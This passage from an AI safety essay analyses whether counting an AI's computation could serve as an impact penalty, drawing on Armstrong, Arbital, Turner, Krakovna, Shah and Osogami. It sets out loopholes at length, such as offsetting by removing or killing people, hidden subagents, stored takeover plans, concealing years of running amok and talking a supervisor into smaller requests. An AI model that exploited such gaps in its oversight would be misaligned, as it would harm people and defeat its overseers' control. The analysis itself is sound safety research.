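Armstrong proposed two ways of choosing the region of space and time to examine. In *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), a bomb and a cloud of antimatter destroy the AI's box, and the comparison covers the "mid future" after the explosion. Later that year, in *Reduced impact AI*, he removed the explosion. Instead, the AI gets an hour of privacy in a room, and then someone overwrites its mind and shakes the room vigorously. The check applies to the surface containing every point fifty years in the future, thickened to about a metre. Anything that gets from now to a time sixty years ahead must cross this surface.

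Write S for the positions and velocities of all the particles on the surface, B for the background knowledge from before the AI started, and X, as before, for the event that the AI starts. The penalty is the AI's estimate of

P(S | X, B) / P(S | ¬X, B)

This ratio is close to 1 if the surface contains almost no evidence about whether the AI ever ran. The real AI estimates what an imaginary version of itself, with almost unlimited time and memory, would conclude from the evidence. The data must be slightly noisy, because in a deterministic universe an ideal reasoner with perfect data could work out the entire past.

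Armstrong didn't design either scheme to count computation, so their consequences for a footprint are inferences. If the count began after the explosion, it would include only machines still running outside the box and omit everything the AI had computed inside it. A long, harmless calculation in the box would no longer raise a false alarm, but a simulation of many people there would also go uncounted.

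Counting only the computation on the fifty-year surface would work badly, because computation takes time. A metre of time, converted at the speed of light, is about 3.3 nanoseconds, and a busy server performs 3.3 million operations in that interval. An AI that ran a thousand servers for 49 years and then switched them off would score zero.

A commenter raised a similar objection to Armstrong's own measure, that the AI could run amok for 49 years and spend the last year restoring the region to the state it would otherwise have been in. Armstrong replied that the AI would have to hide those years from an intelligence greater than itself. It would have to return materials to their places, reproduce the art and engineering of the missing years and create new people with false memories. It would also have to intercept light that had left the Earth, and if it built mirrors around the solar system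 to do this, it would have to hide the mirrors too. The commenter then imagined a comet breaking up into a dust cloud that hid the Earth for 49 years, leaving the AI with only the Earth to restore. Armstrong said he would have to consider this further.

A footprint that covers the whole fifty years would handle both this case and that of the simulated people in the sealed box better. It would include both everything the AI computed while running amok and the work of restoring things afterward, so an AI that tidied up would have a larger footprint than one that didn't.

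Armstrong also suggested using more precise data far from the Earth, which would make it harder for an AI to run amok undetected. A measure of computation could similarly give full weight to places that would otherwise contain almost no computation, such as the seabed or space beyond the Moon, and little weight to places where people live. An AI that sent probes to other planets would then have a large measured impact, which it could not offset by stopping people nearby from thinking, because no people would be there. The drawback is that the AI could do almost anything in a city with little effect on its measured impact.

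Useful answers cause a different problem. In Armstrong's example, the AI supplies coordinates for a laser that destroys a comet on course for the Earth, so the planet's survival is itself evidence that the AI ran. He therefore exempted the answer. The baseline becomes a world in which the AI never started, but random fluctuations in a gas happened to produce the same message. Applied to computation, the footprint is

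F = E[C | X, O] − E[C | ¬X, Õ]

where O means that the AI sends the message and Õ that the gas produces it. If people read the message and build a data centre because of it, the data centre appears in both terms and cancels out. The AI can then give useful answers without a penalty for what people do with them. But it could also deliberately send the plans for a dangerous data centre. Armstrong accepted that the output channel is potentially very dangerous and needs other precautions.

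### Removing one person for a day

A penalty on the total difference from the inaction baseline rewards offsetting. Arbital's example is an AI that cures cancer and then causes enough deaths to keep the world's annual death rate unchanged. In a computation count, a person at 10¹⁵ operations a second contributes 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, so removing one person from the site for a day cancels the server's whole run. The table gives the amounts in server-days.

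| What the AI does | Server | People | Total | Change from doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Makes the clips | 1 | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Makes the clips and removes one person | 1 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| Makes the clips and removes all ten | 1 | 0 | 1 | −9 |

If μ is 0.5, making the clips scores 0.4, and removing one person raises that to 0.9.

The penalty doesn't distinguish between giving someone a day off and murdering her. If the region is just the site, the AI can offset its own computation by sending someone home, where she goes on thinking as usual. If the region is the whole country, sending her home changes nothing, and the AI would have to stop a brain from working altogether. Extending the boundary to include the rented servers therefore also means that the AI would have to kill someone to get this kind of offset. A longer period increases the reward for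 killing. One death at the start of a fifty-year period removes up to about 18,000 server-days of computation, enough to offset running a thousand servers for 18 days.

These figures depend on the estimate of how much computation the brain performs, which is uncertain. To offset a day of the server's computation, a person would have to leave the site for about 14 minutes if her brain performs 10¹⁷ operations a second, or for 100 days if it performs 10¹³.

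Some offsetting is desirable in other settings. Naiff and Goel give the example of a robot that should close a door it opened to get groceries. But when an AI switches off a machine it started, it prevents further operations without reducing the number already performed. To return the total to the baseline, it has to stop computation that would have happened without it, and on a site full of people, much of that computation belongs to the people there.

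### Interference, stasis and chaos

The starting-state baseline gives the AI a reason to interfere even if the AI computes nothing itself. Suppose nine people are on the site when the AI starts, and a tenth arrives at noon. Her arrival adds half a server-day of computation by midnight, so the AI has a reason to lock the gate. The inaction baseline already includes her arrival, so letting her in does not add to the measured impact. But locking her out would still offset half a server-day of the AI's own computation.

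The stepwise inaction baseline can make necessary work count as impact. Naiff and Goel repeat the example of a self-driving car on a bend, which crashes if it does nothing. Similarly, suppose an AI runs the cooling system for a thousand servers that belong to other people and would shut down without it. Keeping them cool causes a thousand more server-days of computation a day than doing nothing, so the penalty gives the AI a reason to let them overheat.

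This baseline can also miss delayed effects. If the AI schedules a thousand servers to start tomorrow, they will start whether or not it does anything tomorrow, so tomorrow's baseline includes them. The designer therefore has to project each action's consequences forward, assuming the AI does nothing afterwards. Naiff and Goel call this an inaction rollout.

A penalty on any departure from the baseline, up or down, gives an AI an incentive for stasis. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that edits its programmers so that they do what they would have done without it, and another that spreads across galaxies to keep everything on its expected course. The incentive would be weaker with a computation count, since the AI would only have to keep one total at its baseline. If people on the site ran extra programs out of curiosity about the paperclips, the AI could use its own server less. If they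 computed less than expected, it could run a pointless loop. But it could also kill all ten people at the start of the day and keep the total the same by running pointless loops on ten servers.

Arbital also describes an AI that plans across several tasks. During the first, it builds a weather-control system so that its actions in the second won't disturb the weather. If impact were measured by computation, the AI would only have to leave its server running a pointless loop when the first task ended. If the baseline for the second task included that loop, the AI could replace the loop with any program without adding to the total.

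Arbital calls the earlier problem with the weather, where chaos hid the effects of deliberate harm, "chaotic permissiveness". Whether a computation count has this problem depends on how the designer compares the two totals. Suppose the world's daily computation is normally distributed with a standard deviation of a million server-days, and that any plan reshuffles it completely, so that the totals with and without the AI are independent. The expected gap between the two actual totals is then about 1.13 million server-days for every plan, and adding a thousand servers raises it by only about 0.28 server-days. The footprint is defined instead as the gap between the two expected totals, which rises by the full thousand server-days.

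Comparing probabilities would hide much of this increase. Armstrong and Levinstein would include a whole county's electricity use among their variables if the AI's share is likely to be too small to distinguish from normal variation. Similarly, adding a thousand servers would change the probability of any range of world totals by at most about 0.04 percentage points.

A comparison of expected totals still doesn't limit which programs run. If the AI changed what the world's computers were doing without changing how much they computed, its footprint would be zero. Arbital also raises the concern that a penalty on foreseeable effects might let an AI release a poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt. A computation count would register such deaths, because the expected total falls whether or not the AI knows who the victims are. But if a fall in the total reduces the penalty, releasing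 the poison would lower the AI's penalty.

### Three repairs and their costs

One fix is to count only increases in computation, measured separately for each brain and machine, so that removing a person would no longer reduce the penalty. A floor of zero on the total would not be enough, because decreases in some brains or machines could still offset increases in others.

The drawback is that the rule would penalise the AI for keeping people alive. If the AI cured a patient who then lived another twenty years, her brain would add about 7,300 server-days, as much as running the server for that long. Arbital lists the growth in population after a cancer cure among the effects that an impact measure should treat as small. The rule would also penalise the AI for moving a job from an old server to a new one, even if the number of operations stayed the same.

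Exempting brains would remove both the penalty for curing the patient and the reward for removing people. But the AI could still switch off other people's machines, including a clinic's server. It would also have a reason to move its own computing into living nerve tissue, so the designer would need to define what counts as a brain. The table compares these repairs separately and together, in server-days. It assumes that the clinic's server is as fast as the AI's, and that any death or removal happens at the start of the day.

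| What the AI does | Net total | Increases only | Net total without brains | Increases only, without brains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs its own server | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also removes one person | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Also switches off the clinic's server | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Also saves someone from dying | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Using both repairs gives the AI no reward or penalty for harming anyone, so it would receive no penalty for killing a person who stood in the way of making paperclips.

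The third repair is to count only the computation that the agent causes. The usual test is whether the computation would have happened without the agent, but this fails when another agent is ready to take over. Arbital credits Armstrong with noticing the problem. Suppose two AIs share a job that takes a thousand server-days, and each would do all of it if the other stopped. The total is a thousand server-days whether or not the first AI works, so its footprint is zero, and so is the second's. The designer could compare this total with what it would be if neither AI worked, but would first have to know which AIs to group together. An AI could also build its own backup during one task and use this loophole in the next.

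Human reactions are even harder to assign. If people see the AI's results and then run their own programs, counting those programs against the AI gives it a reason to control how people react, while excluding them gives it a reason to act through people. In the comments on Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), one commenter asked who is responsible when Alice and Bob's son Carl breaks a vase. The answer depends on Carl's age, among other things, and the commenter expected that a robust measure would need to include many such real-world details. Another participant called responsibility a red herring and said there was already evidence that simple measures work in complex environments.

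### Delegating to a subagent

The post is about agents that avoid a penalty by building a second agent, called a subagent. Armstrong uses a robot on a grid that earns its reward by reaching a blue button. The penalty, a simple version of Turner's measure, depends on how quickly the robot could reach a red button if it tried. The robot starts eight moves from the red button, and in one variant the penalty applies if it comes any closer. The short route to the blue button passes the red one, so the robot has to take a long, winding corridor.

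The robot can do better by assembling a second robot from three pieces lying nearby and sending it down the short route. The first robot is still eight moves from the red button, so its own ability hasn't changed and it incurs no penalty. This only works if it gives up control of the second robot. If the second robot would obey a shout of "go south", the first could have the red button pressed in a single move, and the penalty would apply. The subagent doesn't need a mind, and Armstrong suggests that even a boulder rolling in the right direction would do.

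He concludes more generally that an agent can avoid a penalty on what it could do in future by restricting its own options. In the extreme case, the agent sits in a box inside a subagent that is committed to obeying it in circumstances that will never happen. The subagent can then gather any amount of power. A penalty for losing abilities is harder to avoid this way, because an agent that restricts itself too much becomes less able to reach its goals.

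Naiff and Goel point out that subagents make no difference to a measure based only on the state of the world, such as the twenty billion questions. The same should be true of a count of all the computation in a region, because it would include computation by subagents and by copies of the AI, whether or not the subagents take orders.

This advantage depends on the baseline. Armstrong shows that under the stepwise inaction baseline, an agent can build a subagent and then do nothing forever. The agent's behaviour then matches the baseline, so the penalty is zero whatever the subagent does. A computation count with this baseline would have the same loophole, but inaction rollouts should close it. When the AI starts the subagent, the penalty would include everything the subagent was expected to compute during the counting period. The subagent couldn't behave well only in the rollout, because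 its maker does nothing both there and in reality.

Even then, the count would cover only subagents that compute inside the region during the period. It would miss a subagent on a rented server abroad, one that waited until the period ended, and the boulder. Naiff and Goel add that an agent could persuade a human to act for it instead of building a subagent, and the count would miss that too.

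## Harm that takes little computation, and computation that does no harm

Premise 4 of the argument for the proposal is that a plan that adds little computation changes little that matters to people. This premise would need defending even if a designer could count every operation exactly and had chosen a sensible region, period and baseline.

### Outcomes with the same count

A penalty that depends only on the amount of computation C(o) in an outcome o has the form μ·g(C(o)), where g is some function. Two outcomes with the same C get the same penalty, whatever g and μ are, though people may strongly prefer one of them. The AI therefore chooses between them by the task score u alone, and it brings about the outcome people dread if that outcome scores even a millionth higher.

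This argument applies to any measure that leaves out something people care about, even one that tracks billions of variables, so it can't show by itself that counting computation is a bad idea. It also matters how much worse one outcome can be than another with the same count, and whether an AI would have a reason to bring about the worse one.

Naiff and Goel allow an impact measure to use a feature that nobody cares about for its own sake, as long as a large change in it implies a large change in something people care about. Their example is the Moon disappearing, which would matter because of its knock-on effects. This condition prevents false alarms. Premise 4 requires the converse, that every large change in what people care about comes with a large change in the amount of computation, but computation meets neither condition.

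### Four operations and an archive

Suppose the only copy of a national archive is on the site, encrypted with a 256-bit key. Overwriting the key destroys the archive, because nobody could guess a key that long. A 64-bit processor can overwrite the key in four operations, or 4.6 × 10⁻²⁰ server-days.

If losing the archive raised the AI's task score by 0.01, perhaps by freeing disk space, μ would have to exceed 2 × 10¹⁷ per server-day to deter the AI. At that weight, a day's work on paperclips, a task worth 0.9, would incur a penalty of 2 × 10¹⁷.

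Opening a dam's gates is similar. Suppose a reservoir holds 100 million cubic metres of water, on average 50 metres above the valley floor. An AI that opened every gate at once would release about 5 × 10¹³ joules onto the towns below, as much as the server uses in 570,000 days. The command might take a few thousand operations. A charge for negentropy would include the flood's energy, at least if the water would otherwise have stayed behind the dam for the whole period. A count of operations would leave that energy out, and if it included the computation in people's brains, the drownings would lower the total.

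Both losses are large because people spent decades filling the archive and rivers took months to fill the reservoir. The number of operations in each command is unrelated to how much it destroys.

### A mind replaced by a search for primes

Suppose a server simulates a person at 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the AI replaces her with a program that looks for prime numbers at the same speed. The server performs the same number of operations that day either way, so the footprint is zero. Changing the region or the period wouldn't help, because the operations take place on the same machine at the same times.

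Anyone who doubts that a program could be a person can imagine a clinic's server that calculates radiation doses. If the AI makes the server search for prime numbers instead, the amount of computation stays the same, but patients go untreated. The AI could also leave the program running and change one stored number, so that a patient receives ten times the prescribed dose.

Many commands include a target, and changing the target can change how much harm a command does while barely changing the computation it takes. A bank transfer takes the same number of operations whichever account receives the money, and an autopilot performs about the same computation whether a drone is heading for a warehouse or a crowd.

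A designer could count operations separately for each program, which would show that the simulation had lost a server-day and the search had gained one. But a company that replaced its payroll software would produce the same pattern, so somebody would still have to say which programs matter. The separate counts would also miss the altered radiation dose.

### A long protein simulation

Suppose the AI has to work out how a protein folds. It simulates 100,000 atoms, with 10,000 operations per atom at each time step, or 10⁹ operations a step. Each step covers two femtoseconds (2 × 10⁻¹⁵ seconds), so a millisecond of folding takes 5 × 10¹¹ steps and 5 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 5.8 server-days. Repeating this for a hundred variants of the protein takes about 580 server-days. The simulations produce only a set of files, some heat and an electricity bill, but their footprint is about 10²² times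 as large as that of destroying the archive.

False alarms are the less serious kind of error. Naiff and Goel note that designers can accept overrating some impacts, though this makes the agent less capable. However, designers who want the AI to run the simulation have to set μ low enough to permit it, and the AI could use the permitted computation for something else. If the simulation scores 0.9 on the task, the AI will run it only if μ is below about 0.00155 per server-day. At a μ of 0.0015, the simulation scores 0.03 overall, while a harmful plan that does equally well on the task with 500 server-days scores 0.15.

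The designer could instead treat the simulation as an approved job and add its 580 server-days to the baseline. The AI could then run a different program that used the same number of server-days without a penalty.

### When the careful plan takes more computation

Suppose the AI has to free up space on the site's disks. It can compare all the files and delete only duplicates, or it can delete the oldest files, some of which exist nowhere else. The first method frees slightly more space but takes far more computation. The last column uses a μ of 0.5 per server-day.

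| Plan | u | Server-days | u − 0.5F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Compare all the files and delete duplicates | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| Delete the oldest files | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.8995 |

The AI compares the files if there is no penalty or if the penalty's weight, μ, is below about 0.25. Between 0.25 and 900 it deletes the oldest files, and above 900 it does nothing. Designers who started with a very large μ and lowered it step by step would therefore reach the destructive plan before the one that compares files.

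Naiff and Goel suggest that an agent should perhaps avoid actions off the "efficient frontier", meaning that some other action achieves as much with less impact. That rule wouldn't help here, because neither active plan is better than the other on both the task and the footprint.

The same reversal could occur in many tasks, since precautions such as forecasting, testing and double-checking consist largely of computation. Exempting the first server-day of computation from the penalty would prevent the reversal in this example, because neither plan would be penalized and the AI would compare the files. But the AI would also incur no penalty for overwriting the archive's key.

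### Vases, wheat and hurricanes

Researchers check impact measures against short test cases, many of which come from Krakovna and colleagues, Armstrong and Levinstein, or Arbital. None was written to test a computation count, so the last column of the table is inferred from the definition of the footprint.

| Situation | What people want | What a penalty on the footprint favours |
|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in a robot's path | Walk around it | Walk through it, because a detour takes more steps to control |
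| A robot can shove a box into a corner, where it gets stuck, or take longer and keep it movable | Keep it movable | Shove it into the corner |
| An AI has to grind wheat to make bread, which nobody can undo | Grind it | Grind it, at almost no penalty |
| An AI folds laundry while its owner eats lunch next door | Leave the owner alone | Leave the owner alone |
| An AI has saved a vase from falling off a conveyor belt | Leave the vase where it is safe | Leave it there, because putting it back takes computation |
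| An AI has built a nuclear power station except for its safety systems | Add the safety systems | Stop work |
| An AI paints a car pink, and the owner is about to post about it online | Let the owner post | Let the owner post, because deceiving him would probably take more computation |
| An AI expects its supervisor to request an enormous calculation tomorrow | Don't manipulate him | Talk him into a smaller request |

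The count handles the bread and lunch cases correctly, while some other measures have trouble with them. A penalty on irreversible changes can stop an AI from grinding wheat if μ is too high, and a penalty on all changes gives it a reason to interfere with lunch. The count avoids these problems because it ignores wheat and food, but it also ignores vases, so it gets the first vase case wrong. Although the penalty for a detour is minute, the short route is slightly better for the task, so the AI has no reason to avoid the vase.

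The supervisor's case is more serious. At a μ of 0.0015, the AI would get 0.03 for a calculation like the protein study and almost 0.9 for a small job with the same task score. It would therefore gain about 0.87 by changing the supervisor's mind the evening before.

Armstrong and Levinstein describe a capricious voter whose vote can depend on his breakfast. Under this measure, an AI could serve him the biscuits he prefers without a penalty, as they would want. But an AI that cooked for a thousand such voters, and chose each breakfast for its effect on the election, would also use little computation, apart from what it needed to predict the votes.

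The example that most favours counting computation is an AI that cools a data centre. Whatever the AI does will shift some storms by accident. It could also deliberately send hurricanes into industrial countries so that they stop emitting the gases that warm the planet and make cooling harder. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the host Daniel Filan asked how a hurricane aimed at a city differs from accidental changes in the weather, except that people care more about one than the other.

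Measuring computation might distinguish aiming a hurricane from disturbing the weather by accident, without specifying what people care about, because aiming requires forecasts. Suppose a forecast divides the atmosphere into a billion cells and covers ten days in one-minute steps, with 1,000 operations per cell per step. The forecast takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ operations, or about 14 seconds on the server. An AI that has to try out a million possible interventions needs about 167 server-days, whereas disturbing the weather by accident needs no computation. A penalty on computation could therefore deter an AI from steering hurricanes, but it would equally deter steering one away from a city, which takes the same forecasts.

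### Catastrophes only

A supporter of the proposal could accept every failure described so far, because people can replace a vase and already protect archives and dams with locks, backups and laws. On this defence, the penalty only has to stop an AI from taking permanent control of the world or ending human life. To succeed against people who would resist it, the AI would have to gather resources, anticipate what its opponents will do, and build or take over a great many machines, all of which requires planning and construction over a long period. Operating a dam gate or using an encryption key would not give it control of the world.

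The safety margin could also be large. By the earlier estimate, a project that occupies 100,000 people for three years takes about 110 million server-days of thought. Even if an AI could do the same thinking with a ten-thousandth of the operations, it would need about 11,000 server-days, which is 11 times a limit of 1,000. The designer therefore wouldn't need a precise estimate of the brain's computation or a perfect definition of an operation.

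*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives this defence some support. It describes the amount of computing power as one of the most reliable indicators of a system's potential impact, all else being equal. As developers train models with more of it, the models keep gaining more sophisticated abilities, and a model with millions of users needs a lot of hardware to serve them.

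However, all else would not be equal under an impact penalty. The correlation comes from developers who used more computing power because it made their systems better and more popular. An AI penalised for computation would have a reason to look for ways to have a large effect with little computation, which those developers weren't doing.

### Disasters that spread by themselves

A small act can have an enormous effect if it starts something that multiplies. If each person with a disease infects two others after five days, one case leads to more than eight billion new cases in the 33rd round, after 165 days, though immunity and precautions would slow this in practice. An AI that caused one laboratory accident could start such an outbreak with very few operations. A virus has no processor, so its spread wouldn't add to the count of machine operations. Scientists who then worked on a vaccine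 might add more computation than the AI had.

A supporter could reply that no known disease could wipe out humanity, and that an AI would need a long search to design one that could. This reply is reasonable if the AI has to start from nothing, but it fails if somebody has already done that search.

Machines that copy themselves are easier for the proposal to deal with, because their controllers do compute. Suppose each machine performs 1,000 operations a second, and their number doubles every hour, starting from one:

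| Time since the first machine | Total computation in server-days |
|---|---|
| One day | Less than a millionth |
| Two days | About 12 |
| Three days | About 200 million |

The penalty would be prohibitive if the AI had to estimate the total computation over a week, but almost zero if the counting period ended after a day.

A computer worm could go longer without adding much to the count. One that took over a million machines and ran a billion operations a second on each would add only one server-day of computation each day. If it wiped the machines instead, the total would fall.

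### Plans made in advance

Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations*, explains several ways an agent can separate planning from acting. One run of an AI can store its results, and a different agent can retrieve them later, perhaps without knowing where they came from. An agent can also search many possible sequences of steps, pick a good one, and adjust its own model to produce the whole sequence at once. It can then reason at a high level with little computation because it no longer needs the search.

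The reduction in the penalty could be very large. Suppose an AI used 1,000 server-days last year to make a 10,000-word plan. If a language model uses 10¹² operations per word, it can read the plan in ten seconds on the site's server. With μ at 0.5 per server-day, the penalty for reading the plan is about 0.00006, whereas the penalty for making it would have been 500.

Planning can also be divided among agents. Osogami points out that many people might run the same agent at once without knowing about one another, and that more runs make a catastrophic loophole more likely to be found. If each run had a one-in-a-million chance of finding one, the chance that at least one of a million independent runs would do so is 63%. The total computation would be large, but each agent would be penalised only for its own small share.

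*Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a measure called "output compute", which would include earlier computation. For each output of an AI, it counts all the digital computation whose results could have changed that output, traced back to the point where a human made a significant change to the input. This includes training the model, preparing its data and anything that other AIs contributed.

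Under this rule, the stored plan's total would include its 1,000 server-days, but every output's total would also include the model's training. For a model at California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, training takes about 1.16 million server-days, so the totals for the stored plan and for a cake recipe would differ by less than 0.1%. The designer could leave training out, but that would exempt any plan the AI had learned during training. An AI could also stop the tracing by getting a person to revise its plan. The rule covers only digital computation, so the total for a plan copied from a textbook would leave out the thinking of the people who wrote the book.

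### A cap on computation among other limits

Osogami still sees a use for limits on training computation as part of a wider set of rules. The paper's main proposal is to limit how many actions an agent may take before a human intervenes. If experience shows that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk, regulators could allow sequences of T. From the start, designers would exclude any action that is dangerous in itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon.

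A limit on actions and a limit on computation would each cover some cases that the other misses. Osogami suggests that steps with almost no outside effect, such as internal reasoning, might not count as actions. An AI could then plan for a year without using any of its allowed actions, but it would exceed a limit on computation. A strict limit on actions would stop an AI from writing 10,000 persuasive emails of 300 words each, which would use only about 0.03 server-days.

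Separate caps would work better than one penalty that added everything up, because a high task score couldn't make up for breaking a cap. A cap also puts no price on computation below it, so the AI would have no reason to skip comparing the files. Suppose the caps are 1,000 server-days and 100 actions, and the designer also forbids any action that destroys the archive:

| Plan | Server-days | Actions | What rules it out |
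|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the archive's key | 5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1 | The ban on destroying the archive |
| Work out a takeover from scratch, in secret | 100,000 | 0 | The cap on computation |
| Send 10,000 persuasive emails | 0.03 | 10,000 | The cap on actions |
| Make the clinic's server look for primes | 0 | 1 | Nothing |
| Carry out a stored takeover plan in 50 steps | 0.0001 | 50 | Nothing |

The cap on computation is useful against secret planning, which involves no outward action that anyone could notice. To rule out the last two plans, the designer could forbid more actions. Osogami goes further, holding that an agent isn't fit for use if its possible actions are too open-ended for anyone to make sure that each is safe. But somebody would then have to decide which actions are safe, and that depends on what people were using the machine for, as the example of the clinic's server shows.

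## Whether an impact measure can do without human values

An impact measure is value-agnostic if its definition includes no information about what people want. The computation footprint is one example. A count of operations can't reflect the loss of an archive, because it contains no information about archives or about anyone who might want to read one. Some of the footprint's failures come from counting computation in particular, but others may affect every value-agnostic measure.

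Turner, who proposed penalising changes in an agent's abilities, had two reasons for wanting a value-agnostic measure. First, an impact penalty is a safeguard in case designers give an AI the wrong goals. If the penalty relied on the same description of human values as the goals, one mistake could make both wrong. Second, anyone who could write a measure that reliably distinguished good changes from bad ones could have the AI pursue the good ones, and would hardly need a penalty.

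### Waste, orbits and a bucket of water

Lindner and colleagues describe an AI that runs a chemical plant. Its reward is proportional to the plant's output, and its impact is the mass of waste that the plant releases, compared with none if the plant stands idle. Several reactions make the same product. Some release harmless waste, such as oxygen, and others release poison. The table uses invented figures:

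| Plan | Output score | Tonnes of waste | Score if μ is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the plant idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the reaction that releases poison | 0.9 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Use the reaction that releases oxygen | 0.9 | 3 | 0.6 |

The poisonous reaction scores higher than the harmless one at every positive penalty weight μ, so no weight makes the AI choose the oxygen. When μ is above 0.9, the AI shuts the plant. The same kind of penalty would discourage the AI from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

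The earlier example of an AI that shifts the planets' orbits works the same way. Moving the Earth by one millimetre is a displacement of about 6 × 10²¹ kilogram-metres. Carrying all eight billion people to the far side of the planet is a displacement of about 6 × 10¹⁸, a thousandth as much.

Both examples show that mass is a poor guide to harm. They don't rule out a better value-agnostic measure, because poison and oxygen have different consequences. Poison kills fish and makes wells unusable, so a measure that covered a long enough period could distinguish the two reactions without any information about what people want.

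Armstrong's *Reversible changes* (2019) describes a robot whose shortest path would knock a bucket of water into a swimming pool. Nobody minds if it is ordinary water, but the spill matters if the water is special to someone. The robot moves the same liquid in both cases, so a measure of physical change alone would give both spills the same score.

The two cases differ in one physical respect, the state of the owner's brain. A measure that predicted her behaviour might detect that she would spend the afternoon upset. But if it registered only the size of her reaction, it would count an afternoon of delight the same way.

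On the podcast AXRP, Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who led the work on relative reachability, said it was "probably not possible" for an impact measure to be both value-agnostic and useful. She credited the point to Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. She had doubts about the bucket example, and she also doubted that designers needed a value-agnostic measure. They could put some information about human preferences into how the measure describes the world or how it weights different possibilities. Keeping that information in a separate penalty might at least make the AI's reward easier for people to inspect.

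A participant in the LessWrong discussion *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures* found it hard to see how an impact measure could work with a neutral description of the world, rather than a particular choice of how to represent it. The participant reasoned that a computer doing important work changes the weather and who meets whom, so every useful plan changes the world a great deal at the level of fundamental physics.

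The computation footprint makes such a choice. It ignores who meets whom, but only by ignoring nearly everything else that people care about.

### Shah's three requirements

Shah argues that an impact measure should be objective, safe and useful, but that it is hard for one measure to be all three. An objective measure doesn't depend on human values, a safe one prevents every catastrophe, and a useful one still lets the AI do worthwhile work.

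The first two alone are easy to satisfy. Suppose the task score can't exceed 1, and every plan except doing nothing gets a penalty of 2. The AI then does nothing. Shah gave this example in an online discussion with Turner to show that a measure could meet most of Turner's requirements and still be worthless.

His other example is AlphaGo, the program that defeated leading players of the board game Go. If people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A value-agnostic measure would give AlphaGo the same score whether or not people cared, so a penalty with a given weight would either permit a catastrophe in the world where they did or block a harmless program in ours.

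The same reasoning works for any pair of events. For any harmless event and any catastrophe, we can imagine people whose preferences about the two are reversed. A value-agnostic measure scores each event the same regardless of those preferences, so a weight that protects us would not protect them. Therefore, no useful value-agnostic measure can protect every conceivable set of preferences. But designers only need to protect the preferences people actually have, and those may have enough in common for a general measure to work.

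Turner's reply relied on that possibility. He thought real catastrophes destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals, whereas people who lose to a program at Go can still switch it off. He asked for an example of a terrible outcome with low objective impact, and said he had yet to see one, although one might exist.

The erased archive and the opened dam don't meet this challenge, because they have a low impact only if impact means computation, and both leave people unable to do many things they could do before. The other participants suggested three different cases.

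One objection involved a hidden subagent that takes only resources that would otherwise go to waste, and cancels every change that the impact measure could detect. Turner answered that his measure would register the change in available resources. This answer is reasonable if the measure covers goals that need those resources, but the subagent's purpose is to find whatever the measure omits.

Wei Dai suggested a goal such as never causing extreme suffering, including in a computer simulation. Turner accepted that impact measures did nothing about suffering inside an AI's own reasoning. The mathematics he used treats the agent as separate from the world, so its thoughts can't count as an effect on it. He doubted that people have goals with the word "never" in them, and argued that what matters is being able to recover from whatever happens.

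That answer seems weak, because recovery doesn't undo the suffering. Counting computation has an advantage here, as it did with the simulated people in the sealed box, unless the designer exempts the AI's own computer.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, made the third suggestion. He expected the most likely disaster to be gradual. In this scenario, AI makes the world change faster, people rely on it for more and more decisions, and over months or years they lose the ability to choose where things are going. But people also want AI to do useful work with large effects, such as negotiating agreements and improving institutions. It isn't obvious that the disaster would have a greater objective impact than this work.

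Turner replied that each low-impact AI would change the world by only a limited amount, and that their answers might help researchers solve the remaining problems. He hoped that the combined impact of several such AIs would not exceed the sum of their individual limits. But with a million AIs, that sum could still be very large.

Neither man claimed to have settled the question. Shah said he hadn't proved that the three requirements conflict, but he wanted anyone who proposed a measure to explain why his argument didn't apply to it. Turner thought progress had been slow partly because researchers were too ready to believe such measures impossible. In a comment on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), he wrote that he no longer regarded his own list of requirements as a guide, but that Shah's three were about right.

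### Relative reachability

If all catastrophes remove options, a designer could try to measure options directly. Relative reachability does this by comparing the world states an agent can still reach with those it could have reached from the baseline.

Let a be the actual state and b the baseline state. For any other state x, define r(b, x) as γⁿ, where n is the number of steps the agent needs to get from b to x, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If the agent can't get there at all, r is 0. The measure is then

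d = average over all states x of max[r(b, x) − r(a, x), 0]

Suppose that γ is 0.95 and that a state with an intact vase is five steps away in the baseline, so its r is 0.77. If the agent breaks the vase, and reaching that state now takes 25 steps including the repair, r falls to 0.28 and the state contributes about 0.50 to the average. If nobody can repair the vase, r falls to 0 and the state contributes the full 0.77.

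The simplest version ignores the number of steps and gives every reachable state a score of 1. For example, suppose a robot in a room of three squares by three can push a box but can't pull it. If the box starts in the middle, the robot can eventually get it to any of the nine squares. Once the box is against a wall, the robot can only slide it along that wall, which leaves three squares. Once the box is in a corner, the robot can't move it at all. If only the box's position counts, the penalty is 6/9 for pushing it against a wall and 8/9 for pushing it into a corner.

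A cruder measure would depend only on whether the robot can restore the starting state. It would give the wall and the corner the same penalty, since neither push is reversible. Krakovna told AXRP that this happened in one of her team's gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds made of squares. The robot had to push a box out of its way and couldn't restore the starting position whichever way it pushed. An ordinary learning agent took the shortest route and left the box stuck in a corner.

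Another gridworld tested whether a penalty would make an agent interfere with people. Sushi moves along a conveyor belt to a person who will eat it, while the agent has an unrelated task on the other side. Eating the sushi makes some states unreachable, so an agent penalized whenever a state becomes unreachable has a reason to push the sushi off the belt. The inaction baseline removes this incentive, because the person would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing.

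The test was flawed because the crude measure based on restoring the starting state should have made the agent take the sushi, but didn't. Once the belt had moved, no plan could restore the starting state, so every plan had the same penalty.

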